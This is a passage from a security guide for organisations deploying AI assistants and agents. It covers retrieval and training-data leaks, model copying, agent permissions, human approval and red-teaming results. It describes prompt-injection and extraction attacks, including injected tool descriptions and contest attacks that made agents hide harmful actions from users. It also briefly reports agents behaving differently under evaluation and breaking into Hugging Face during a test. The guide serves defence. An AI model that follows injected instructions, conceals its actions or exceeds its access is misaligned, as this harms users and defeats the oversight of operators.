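Recommending an input guardrail, as GovTech does, solves only part of the problem. An assessor can easily confirm that a company has one, but every filter that Nasr and colleagues broke would also pass that check.

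A better baseline could require the system owner to list every source of untrusted text, state which actions that text can influence, and have someone who knows the defences try to trigger each action. An assessor could ask for evidence of all three, and the requirements would not date quickly because they do not depend on a particular technology. The retailer does not need to wait for a standards body to adopt such a rule, because it already marked the untrusted text and the reachable systems when it mapped its assistant. In the form-based version, a stranger's email can trigger only one action by itself, a standard reply about a parcel.

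## Keep data and models from leaking

An AI system can leak information even without prompt injection. A retrieval store may show users documents they aren't allowed to see, and a model may repeat text from its training data. An attacker can also use a model's answers to work out whose records it was trained on, or to train a copy of the model. Retrieval leaks are a concern for almost every enterprise that connects a model to its files. The other leaks matter most to organisations that train a model on private data or own one worth copying.

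### Documents the user may not see

Suppose the insurer's staff have an assistant that answers questions from the company's shared files. An indexing program has split the files into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. This ranking doesn't depend on who is asking. If the indexing program could read every file, a junior employee who asks what claims managers earn may get an answer from a salary spreadsheet that she does not have permission to open.

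The insurer could use the system prompt to tell the model to keep salaries confidential, but the model might not follow that instruction. It is much safer for the software to check the employee's permissions and remove passages they aren't allowed to see before those passages reach the prompt, because the model can't reveal text it never received.

The check has to use current permissions. If the index copies them every Sunday, someone who leaves the fraud team on Monday can read its files through the assistant for another six days. Summaries and saved conversations need the same restrictions as the files behind them. The check also can't correct permissions that were wrong from the start. A company may have sensitive files that all staff can open but nobody has noticed, and a good search tool will find them.

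NSA prefers attribute-based rules to role-based ones for access to the model, and the same preference makes sense for documents. A "claims staff" role might give an adjuster access to every claim, while an attribute-based rule can limit her to the claims she is assigned.

### Training data that the model repeats

A model memorises a passage when its weights encode the passage so strongly that the model assigns very high probability to the exact wording. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test, in which researchers give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

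Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these work unevenly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, told it to continue verbatim, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after the researchers tried 258 garbled versions of the request. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and stopped after one chapter, about 4% of the book.

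Those figures are not typical. The researchers tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. A famous novel has probably also appeared in web data many times, unlike a customer's address.

Fine-tuning is a greater worry for the insurer because a private dataset is small and training often passes over it several times. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model the text that came before a phone number in an email. If the training data included that email once, the models completed the number correctly 33.5% and 44.8% of the time. With five copies, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

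These rates probably overstate the insurer's risk. The attacker already had the rest of the email, and the Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen them before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided the second problem by adding invented personal details to medical and legal conversations. They also tested an attacker who knew only a person's name. On the medical data, this attacker's best 50 guesses included the right email address 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. The attacker almost never recovered a date of birth (0.2%).

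Larger models leaked more. When the attacker also had a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the success rate for guessing an email address within five tries by 4.8 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no increase.

The retailer has no training data of its own, so this kind of leak matters to it only if its supplier trains on customers' emails.

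### Whether a record was in the training set

A model tends to predict text it was trained on more confidently than similar new text. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data by comparing the model's confidence in it with the confidence expected from a model that wasn't trained on it. Some attackers train substitute models for this comparison.

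The method has worked poorly on large pretrained models. Al Sahili and colleagues cite a benchmark in which most attacks did little better than guessing. They also cite a critique of the tests behind many reported successes. In those tests, the texts inside and outside the training set differed so much that a program could tell them apart by vocabulary alone, without using the model.

Confidence was more informative in the team's own fine-tuned models. A correctly recovered phone number had higher confidence than a wrong one about 91% of the time, so an attacker who extracts a number can also judge fairly well whether it is correct.

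How much a person's membership in a dataset reveals about them depends on the dataset. A customer's presence in a set of suspected fraud claims would be damaging, but presence in a list of all the insurer's policyholders would reveal much less.

ETSI defines a related attack, model inversion, as inferring sensitive information about training data from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker who knows everything in a patient's record except one test result could try each possible result and keep the one that best fits the model's prediction. This attack can affect predictive models as well as language models.

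### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation and often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Lawfare, a law and security publication, treats "distillation attacks" and model extraction as the same thing.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies describe resellers that hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions shared among developers, and software that switches to another route when a supplier blocks one.

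China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation "is a common practice" that US companies also use, Associated Press (2026) reported. In its first reply to accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the ministry had already denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

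The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so much of the dispute is about how the companies got access and whether they broke the suppliers' terms. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) supports the agencies' general claim, drawing on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in training. It does not support every detail of the advisory. For example, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

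Most enterprises don't own a model that a rival would bother to copy. A company that sells fraud detection is an exception, because a thief could use a good copy of its detector to practise evading the original without triggering alerts.

### Limit queries and what they return

Provision 5.2.2-2 of the European standard requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to apply controls that reduce attacks through it. ETSI gives query rate limits as an example, so they are not compulsory.

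Rate limits work badly against someone with many accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if the campaign lasted a month. A limit low enough to stop this would also block many honest customers. The fraud detection company can set tighter limits because it knows roughly how many transactions each client processes.

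NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing what they find with other model and cloud providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This is risky because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Suspending the account would be fairer, since the customer could at least object.

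Owners can also limit the information in each answer, and NSA advises that APIs return only the minimum data a task needs. The attack by Furukawa and Oprea relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which some APIs return along with the text. The insurer has no reason to show these probabilities to its assistant's users. But hiding them would not stop every attack, since Ahmed and colleagues recovered whole books from text alone.

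### Reduce what the model can learn

Data minimisation is more dependable, because a model cannot memorise a phone number that was never in its data. To fine-tune a model to write in the company's style, the insurer probably doesn't need real names or policy numbers. It can keep customers' details in the retrieval store, where access checks apply. It should also remove duplicates from the training data, given how much repetition helped the attacker in the Enron experiment. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can also memorise personal data that appears only in the inputs, so cleaning just the example answers is not enough.

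Automatic scrubbing misses some personal details and mislabels other text. When Furukawa and Oprea used Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source tool that replaces personal details with labels, it missed nearly half the mentions of locations and mistook some medication quantities for dates of birth. A model trained on the scrubbed data also learned to write labels where it should have used real details, such as the user's name in an email. On medical tasks that needed personal information, only 64.3% of its responses were free of stray labels, compared with 100% without scrubbing.

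Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S, a training method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Practical versions usually add a very small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. But if a customer wrote five of the emails in the dataset, the limit for all five together is e⁵, or about 148 times, which offers little protection.

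Differentially private training caps each example's influence and adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Furukawa and Oprea cite earlier work that found models became substantially less useful at the privacy levels needed to protect personal details. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy greatly reduced leaks in some settings but could make training unstable. The insurer should first remove data it doesn't need, and consider differential privacy only if the remaining records are both sensitive and necessary.

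### Encrypt files and protect the weights

The NSA recommends encrypting stored weights, outputs and logs, and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to protect them. Encryption protects the files if someone copies them, but it doesn't prevent leaks through the system's answers, because the running system has to decrypt whatever it uses. Logs also need access limits, because they may contain every question and retrieved passage, and anyone who can read them can bypass the per-user checks.

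Someone who steals a model's weights can query it without limits and see every probability it computes. NSA advises isolating the weights and requiring two people to approve access. This applies to small models too. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes to the original model that is easy to copy and may hold what the model memorised from customers' records. The retailer rents its model, so it has no weights to guard, but it must protect its API key.

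### Retire data and models

Under Principle 13 of the European standard, an owner or developer that decommissions a model or system must involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). The principle's title mentions model disposal, but this provision does not list the model among the things to delete. Read literally, it might let the insurer delete its training files and keep a model that can still reproduce parts of them.

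Secure deletion of a fine-tuned model should cover the weights and every copy of them. Removing one customer's records from the model is harder, because no particular weight holds them. The clearest solution is to delete the fine-tuned version and fine-tune the original model again without those records.

| To remove | Delete or replace | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the retrieval store | The file, its passages and their embeddings | Saved answers, logs, backups |
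| One customer's records in a fine-tuned model | The records and the fine-tuned weights, then train again without the records | Older versions of the model |
| A whole fine-tuned model | The weights or adapter | Versions saved during training, the hosting supplier's copy, models trained on its answers |

If the insurer encrypted every copy, it can destroy the keys instead of finding and deleting each backup. Training a separate adapter for each business line would also help, since a deletion request would then affect only one adapter.

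Other options need less computation than retraining but give less assurance. Machine unlearning adjusts the weights to reduce a record's influence without training the model again. The owner can test the result by trying to extract the record, but a failed attempt does not prove that the record is gone. An output filter can block a customer's name, but Furukawa and Oprea point out that this kind of defence leaves the memorised information in the model.

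When an organisation transfers a model or its training data to someone else, ETSI also requires secure disposal (5.5.1-1), presumably of the copies the organisation keeps. This does not protect customers whose details the model has memorised, because the recipient gets those details with the weights.

### What the guidance leaves to data protection law

ETSI names model inversion and membership inference as threats to consider, and recommends that developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its training data (5.2.5-4). It has a general requirement to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, but does not mention retrieval stores, differential privacy or unlearning. A company could therefore follow ETSI's list of AI-specific attacks and still overlook sensitive files in a retrieval store, such as a salary spreadsheet.

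ETSI requires owners to tell end-users how the system will use and store their data, including any use for retraining (5.3.1-1). It does not settle whether a company may train on personal data at all, how long it may keep the data, or when a person can demand erasure. Sotiropoulos says privacy and data protection law covers "a very small part" of the UK Code, and refers readers to regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office. The insurer should get answers before it fine-tunes, because honouring a single erasure request later could mean retraining the model.

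## Limit what AI agents can do

An AI agent can move money, delete files and send messages as well as leak data. Its permissions limit the harm it can do, whether the cause is a malicious instruction hidden in an email, a stolen password or a misread request. Before letting an agent act, the owner should work out the worst it could do with its current access, then reduce that access until the business could survive the worst case.

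### Permissions and the size of the damage

ASD and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". Their examples of excessive access are a calendar bot that can open everyone's meetings, not just the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Both could do their jobs with less access, so the excess only makes an attack or a mistake worse.

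ASD's procurement scenario shows how broad access can turn an agent into a confused deputy. To avoid delays, a company gives its purchasing agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out because it has permission to change contracts and approve payments, which the attacker does not. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks normal because every entry shows a trusted account using its own permissions.

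The company probably rated the tool as low-risk because it did little by itself. The company should have based the rating on what the agent could do after reading the tool's output. It could also have let the agent draft contract changes but not sign them, and limited the agent's payments to vendors already on file.

### Harm without an attacker

The same permissions also matter even when nobody is attacking. ASD warns that agents may misread vague instructions, pursue a goal to extremes, or combine tools in sequences nobody planned. If the retailer told its email assistant to keep complaints to a minimum, the assistant might refund everyone who complained.

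Agents that work together can also make each other's errors worse. In another ASD scenario, separate agents look up information, plan a job and carry it out. A small flaw in their coordination makes them keep replanning and passing on vague subtasks, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true. A malicious tool does further damage, but only after the system has begun to fail. A limit on tool calls per job would probably have stopped the problem early.

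Testing cannot rule out such behaviour, partly because agents may act differently when evaluated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

ASD recommends giving every agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register.

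Suppose the retailer's email assistant shares a database account with an agent that reorders stock. The retailer can't give the two agents different rights or tell from its logs which one changed a record. If one misbehaves, the retailer has to cut off both. Running an agent under an employee's login causes the same problems and also gives the agent access to everything that employee can open.

Credentials should also expire quickly. A thief can use a permanent key until somebody notices, but a token that lasts ten minutes and covers one order is of little use to them. ASD recommends using credentials that expire when the job is done, and issuing those for high-impact actions only when they are needed. This protects against stolen credentials, but not against an attacker who controls the agent and can request new ones.

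### Approved tools, and a check on every action

ASD advises owners to restrict agents to a list of approved tools and versions, and to verify those tools regularly. Otherwise, an agent that can search for new tools might install a malicious one during a job.

Approved tools still need limits. In a third scenario, ASD describes an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions at start-up and reuses the results. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent uses those old results to reach account functions that should require a new check each time. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the company has not separated its agents properly.

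The retailer's software should check every refund request just before payment. It can confirm that the order belongs to the customer whose email the assistant is answering, that the customer paid for it, and that nobody has already refunded it. Ordinary code can make these checks without considering the model's reasons. The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions, or it could remove the checks.

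Isolation limits how far damage from a compromised agent can spread. A sandbox, for example, restricts a program to certain files and network addresses. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The retailer's assistant has only a few fixed connections, so a sandbox would need little upkeep. A programmer's agent may need a new package or service several times a day, so it is tempting to have the agent ask a person for permission instead.

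### A cap on refunds

The form-based version of the retailer's assistant sends every refund to an employee. Suppose the retailer wants some of that time back, so it lets the assistant issue up to 20 refunds a day of no more than $50 each. Staff check the refunds often enough to notice fraud within three days. The most an attacker can take through the assistant is then:

$50 per refund × 20 refunds per day × 3 days = $3,000

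This figure holds even if every malicious email works, so unlike the expected losses in the retailer's risk assessment, it doesn't depend on a guess about how many fraudsters will write in or how often they will succeed.

How well the limit works depends on how the retailer builds it. If the daily count resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before midnight can collect refunds on four calendar days within 72 hours, totaling $4,000. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours closes that gap. The limit also has to be in the payment software, because an email containing malicious instructions could override a limit in the system prompt. But someone who steals the retailer's payment key could bypass that software, so the payment provider should also enforce the limit if it can.

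The maximum loss depends just as much on detection time. If the employee who checks refunds goes on holiday and nobody looks for two weeks, the maximum rises to $14,000. The cap can also delay refunds to honest customers. If 30 of them are due small refunds on a busy day, ten have to wait for an employee, and an attacker who uses up the daily allowance can make all 30 wait.

The $3,000 covers refunds only. In the risk assessment, the retailer put the cost of one leak of customer records at $200,000, and a cap on refunds would not prevent a leak. Each type of action needs its own limit, and some harm is hard to express in dollars. The limits in this table are invented, but they would suit a shop that receives about 1,000 emails a week.

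| Action | Limit | Worst case in three days | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | $50 each, 20 a day | $3,000 lost | Only before the money leaves |
| Open a customer's record | 200 customers a day | 600 customers' details exposed | No |
| Send a reply | 200 a day, only to the address on the account | 600 false or offensive messages | No, only send a correction |
| Change a delivery address | Employee must approve | Depends on how carefully the employee checks | Until the parcel leaves |

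The second row shows why a rate limit is a poor defence against leaks. Exposing 600 customers' details would still be a serious breach, and finding it on the third day would not undo the leak. Restricting each search to the customer who wrote in and replying only to the address on the account are more useful.

### How carefully people approve requests

ASD recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. The guidance says much less about whether the person approving will notice a bad request.

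The best available evidence comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so how often people stop a dangerous one is a better measure of how carefully they review them. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue".

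An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, and missed 116. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier in place of most manual approvals. Anthropic sells Claude Code and made the comparison while explaining why it had changed the default, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. An attacker who can keep rewording a request may also get more commands past the classifier than the test suggests. The results may not apply to other kinds of work. A shop employee who sees three refund requests a day might read them more carefully than a programmer who sees a hundred commands.

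Even so, a 13.6% detection rate is low enough that owners should not assume approval works. When human oversight is one of the controls on a risk, ETSI requires the developer or system owner to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures that make it effective (5.1.4-3). The retailer could verify its approval step by adding 20 simulated fraudulent requests to the queue over a month, with payment disabled. If staff approve 15 of them, the retailer should not count on approval to stop fraud.

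Asking users for approval less often should help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they wanted a different feature. The figure is still a reason to try asking users to approve a whole job at once, provided that software stops the agent from departing from the approved plan.

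The retailer could let the assistant issue refunds of up to $50 under the daily cap and require an employee's approval for anything larger. The approval screen should show the order, the amount paid and any earlier refunds directly from the database. If it showed only the assistant's summary, an email that misled the assistant might mislead the employee too.

### Actions that can be undone

Some mistakes will get past every check, so ASD also recommends making actions reversible and keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of an agent. The retailer could hold each refund for 24 hours. If staff discover a fraud at the end of the third day, they can cancel the last day's 20 refunds, which cuts the maximum loss from $3,000 to $2,000. Most honest customers would probably accept the extra day's wait.

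The assistant could mark a record as deleted and leave the actual deletion to a separate program 30 days later. The retailer should also keep earlier copies of the assistant's memory, because reinstalling the software won't help if the assistant then reads a false note that an attacker planted in its memory earlier.

A company can apologize for a wrong email sent by an AI agent but cannot unsend it. Actions that cannot be undone need stricter limits in advance, especially emails that contain personal data or make a promise to a customer.

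### Protocols for tools and other agents

Many agents connect to tools through a shared protocol, such as the Model Context Protocol, instead of custom code. The tool's server sends a description of each function it offers, and the agent's software adds these descriptions to the prompt. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to the model's input twice, first in the description and then in the tool's result.

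ASD warns that tools can send almost any instruction back to the model this way. Agents are also more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker could describe a malicious currency converter as the required first step for every payment, and an agent might call it before paying an invoice. ASD recommends checking what tools return and using standard descriptions without persuasive language. Checks on results have the same difficulty as other filters for injected text, so it is safer to connect fewer tools and limit what the agent can do after using them.

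Other protocols, such as Agent2Agent, let one agent find another and hand it a task. An attacker may read or alter the messages between them, or resend an old one. If the retailer's payment agent accepts a copy of yesterday's valid refund request, it may pay the refund twice. ASD recommends that both agents prove their identity when they connect, and that each message carry proof that it is unaltered and recent.

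These measures show which agent sent a request, but not why. If instructions injected through an email have taken over the assistant, it will still identify itself correctly when it asks the payment agent for a refund. The payment agent then becomes the confused deputy. It should check the request against the rights of the customer who started the process, rather than assume that another agent's request is legitimate. ASD also says that any permission one agent passes to another should have an expiry date and a record of who granted it.

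Singapore's agent addendum covers the risks of tool and agent-to-agent protocols in annexes B and C. An owner who connects agents from several suppliers should read both annexes, because the European standard does not mention either kind of protocol.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence from Binance's own report:

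1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September, a fake recruiter contacted a second engineer. During an interview, he downloaded an "assignment" onto his work computer, and it ran malicious code.
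3. On 20 October, the attackers used an internal AI tool through that computer to compromise the machines of the first engineer and a third one. On the first engineer's machine they found a token that allowed him to deploy software.
4. On 29 October, they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a program, and triggered the theft. Five wallets sent out their funds within four minutes.

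Muncaster does not explain how the AI tool gave access to the other two computers, so it is unclear whether this was a confused deputy or an ordinary flaw in the tool. Either way, a tool that gives access to several engineers' computers needs protection as strong as that of those computers. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

Ori Segal, whose company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The other steps used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. His argument supports treating AI tools as part of ordinary access control. If Binance had secured only the AI tool, the attackers would still have had access to one engineer's computer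 and could have searched for a powerful token.

A narrower or shorter-lived token might have helped. The attackers used the stolen credentials nine days after they targeted the engineer's machine. If they still controlled the machine, though, they could perhaps have obtained a new token. A daily review protects the retailer because it can lose only $1,000 in a day, but it would have been too slow to stop the four-minute theft. If a system can send out billions in minutes, a limit has to block the transfers before anyone has time to notice them.

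Segal also suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report that they may have run something unsafe during a job interview, since reporting it means admitting to job hunting.

### How much the guidance lets agents do

The European standard never mentions agents, but its main rule that applies to them is provision 5.1.2-6. It requires developers and owners to risk-assess an AI system's permissions on other systems and grant them "only... as required for functionality". The company in the procurement scenario would have broken this rule, since it gave its agent extra access to save time. But a retailer whose assistant could refund any amount might comply, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job. The standard does not require a cap on how often or how heavily an agent uses a permission, and provision 5.1.4-1 only recommends that systems allow human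 oversight.

ASD offers far more controls but still advises keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are immature. Many tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so owners cannot reliably confirm that an agent is secure. Until the practices, methods and standards mature, ASD advises owners to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

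Companies already use agents more freely than this. In software, Anthropic lists teams at Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health that use auto mode as their production default. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. Anthropic supplies the product and chose these examples, so they show that some companies work this way, but not how many.

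Whether that breaks ASD's advice depends on what the agent can access. An agent that writes code in a sandbox for a person to review before release could be doing low-risk work, but the work is no longer low-risk if the agent also has a token to deploy software, as the Binance theft shows. Owners should therefore apply the advice to each permission rather than to a category of work such as "coding" or "customer service".

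ASD's recommendation to introduce agents in phases is easier to follow than its blanket limit. The retailer could start with an assistant that only drafts replies, then let it send routine ones, and finally let it issue refunds of up to $50. Even drafting involves customers' personal details, so the retailer should record that it accepts the risk from the first phase. It should also keep the refund cap after a successful trial, since a month without fraud might only mean that no one had attempted it.

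## Test before release and after every change

The retailer should have someone attack the assistant on purpose before a real fraudster does. A test can prove that a system is weak, but a clean result only puts an upper limit on how weak it is likely to be, and only against attacks like those tested. The result also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model.

### Four kinds of test

In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for weak passwords, unpatched servers and overly broad permissions, and try to break in through them. They can also check the code around the model. For the retailer, they would try a refund of $50.01, a 21st refund within 24 hours, and a refund on someone else's order. Because these limits are ordinary code, a few well-chosen attempts at each one are good evidence of whether it works, but testers learn little from them about which emails can mislead the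 model.

A program can test the model directly by sending the assistant a fixed set of known attacks and counting the successes. The test takes little effort and is repeatable, so it is useful for comparing two versions of the same system, but it misses new attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated jailbreak attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with prompt injection.

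Automated tools can imitate an attacker who adapts. One such tool, Shade, from the security company Gray Swan, learns from its attempts on a set of test scenarios. Its success rate means little unless the tester also describes the version used, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model shows. In coding tasks, one version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on another model, Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93%. Neither figure predicts how often attacks on a deployed system would succeed, because both versions had practised on the same 40 scenarios they were tested on, an advantage real attackers rarely have.

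In human red teaming, skilled people try to break the system by any route they can think of. They find attacks that a program would not try, and they can combine a misleading email with an ordinary software flaw. But they are expensive, and a failed attempt may only show that the testers weren't good enough.

### What a clean result means

Suppose testers send 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. The rule of three generalizes this result to any number of attacks, putting the 95% upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n failures and no successes.

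As in the earlier example, a 1% success rate still gives an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The table applies the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, to other rates.

| Independent attacks, all failed | The true success rate could still be | Attacker's chance in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
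| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, they could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

Both the 1% and the 63% are too low if the attacker adapts. The 1% limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test, and a fraudster may think of something the testers didn't. If the 300 attempts were ten wordings sent 30 times each, they are evidence about only those ten wordings. The 63% holds only if the attacker's hundredth try is no more likely to succeed than the first, but a real attacker learns from failures.

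An average success rate per attempt can also overstate the risk from repeated attacks. In a Gray Swan test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. An owner whose system is easy to attack faces more risk than the average suggests, so owners should ask for results by scenario as well as by attempt. The weaker version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5, but with 200 attempts at each scenario it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40.

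### Two public contests

The biggest red-teaming exercises have been contests with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every type of behaviour tested. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, which is a concern for any assistant that reads strangers' emails. The organisers then reran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. With ten tries per behaviour, most models broke the rules on nearly every behaviour.

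*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with a stricter definition of success. The agent usually had to carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

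The two contests defined success differently, so comparing their success rates does not show whether agents improved between them. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates from their contest as real-world attack rates. Unlike a stranger writing to the retailer, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas, and a short test will find only some of the weaknesses. Attacks that had worked often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, so a tester should repeat a promising attack several times before discarding it.

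### How newer models compare

Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark, and newer models differ widely on it. In July 2026, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). By September, Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios. On the larger set, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

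Anthropic published these comparisons, which favour its own models, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The gaps are large enough to matter when choosing a supplier, but they are less useful for predicting how a particular system will perform, because the same model can do well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The retailer therefore has to test its own assistant, with its own tools and instructions.

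### Duties in the European standard

Principle 9 of the European standard covers testing, and three provisions elsewhere deal with evaluating released models and updates.

| Provision | Who | What | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Security-test models, applications and systems before releasing them | Required |
| 5.2.5-2 | Owner | Test before deployment, with the developer's support | Required |
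| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Use independent testers with relevant technical skills | Recommended |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Share findings with the owner | Recommended |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Required |
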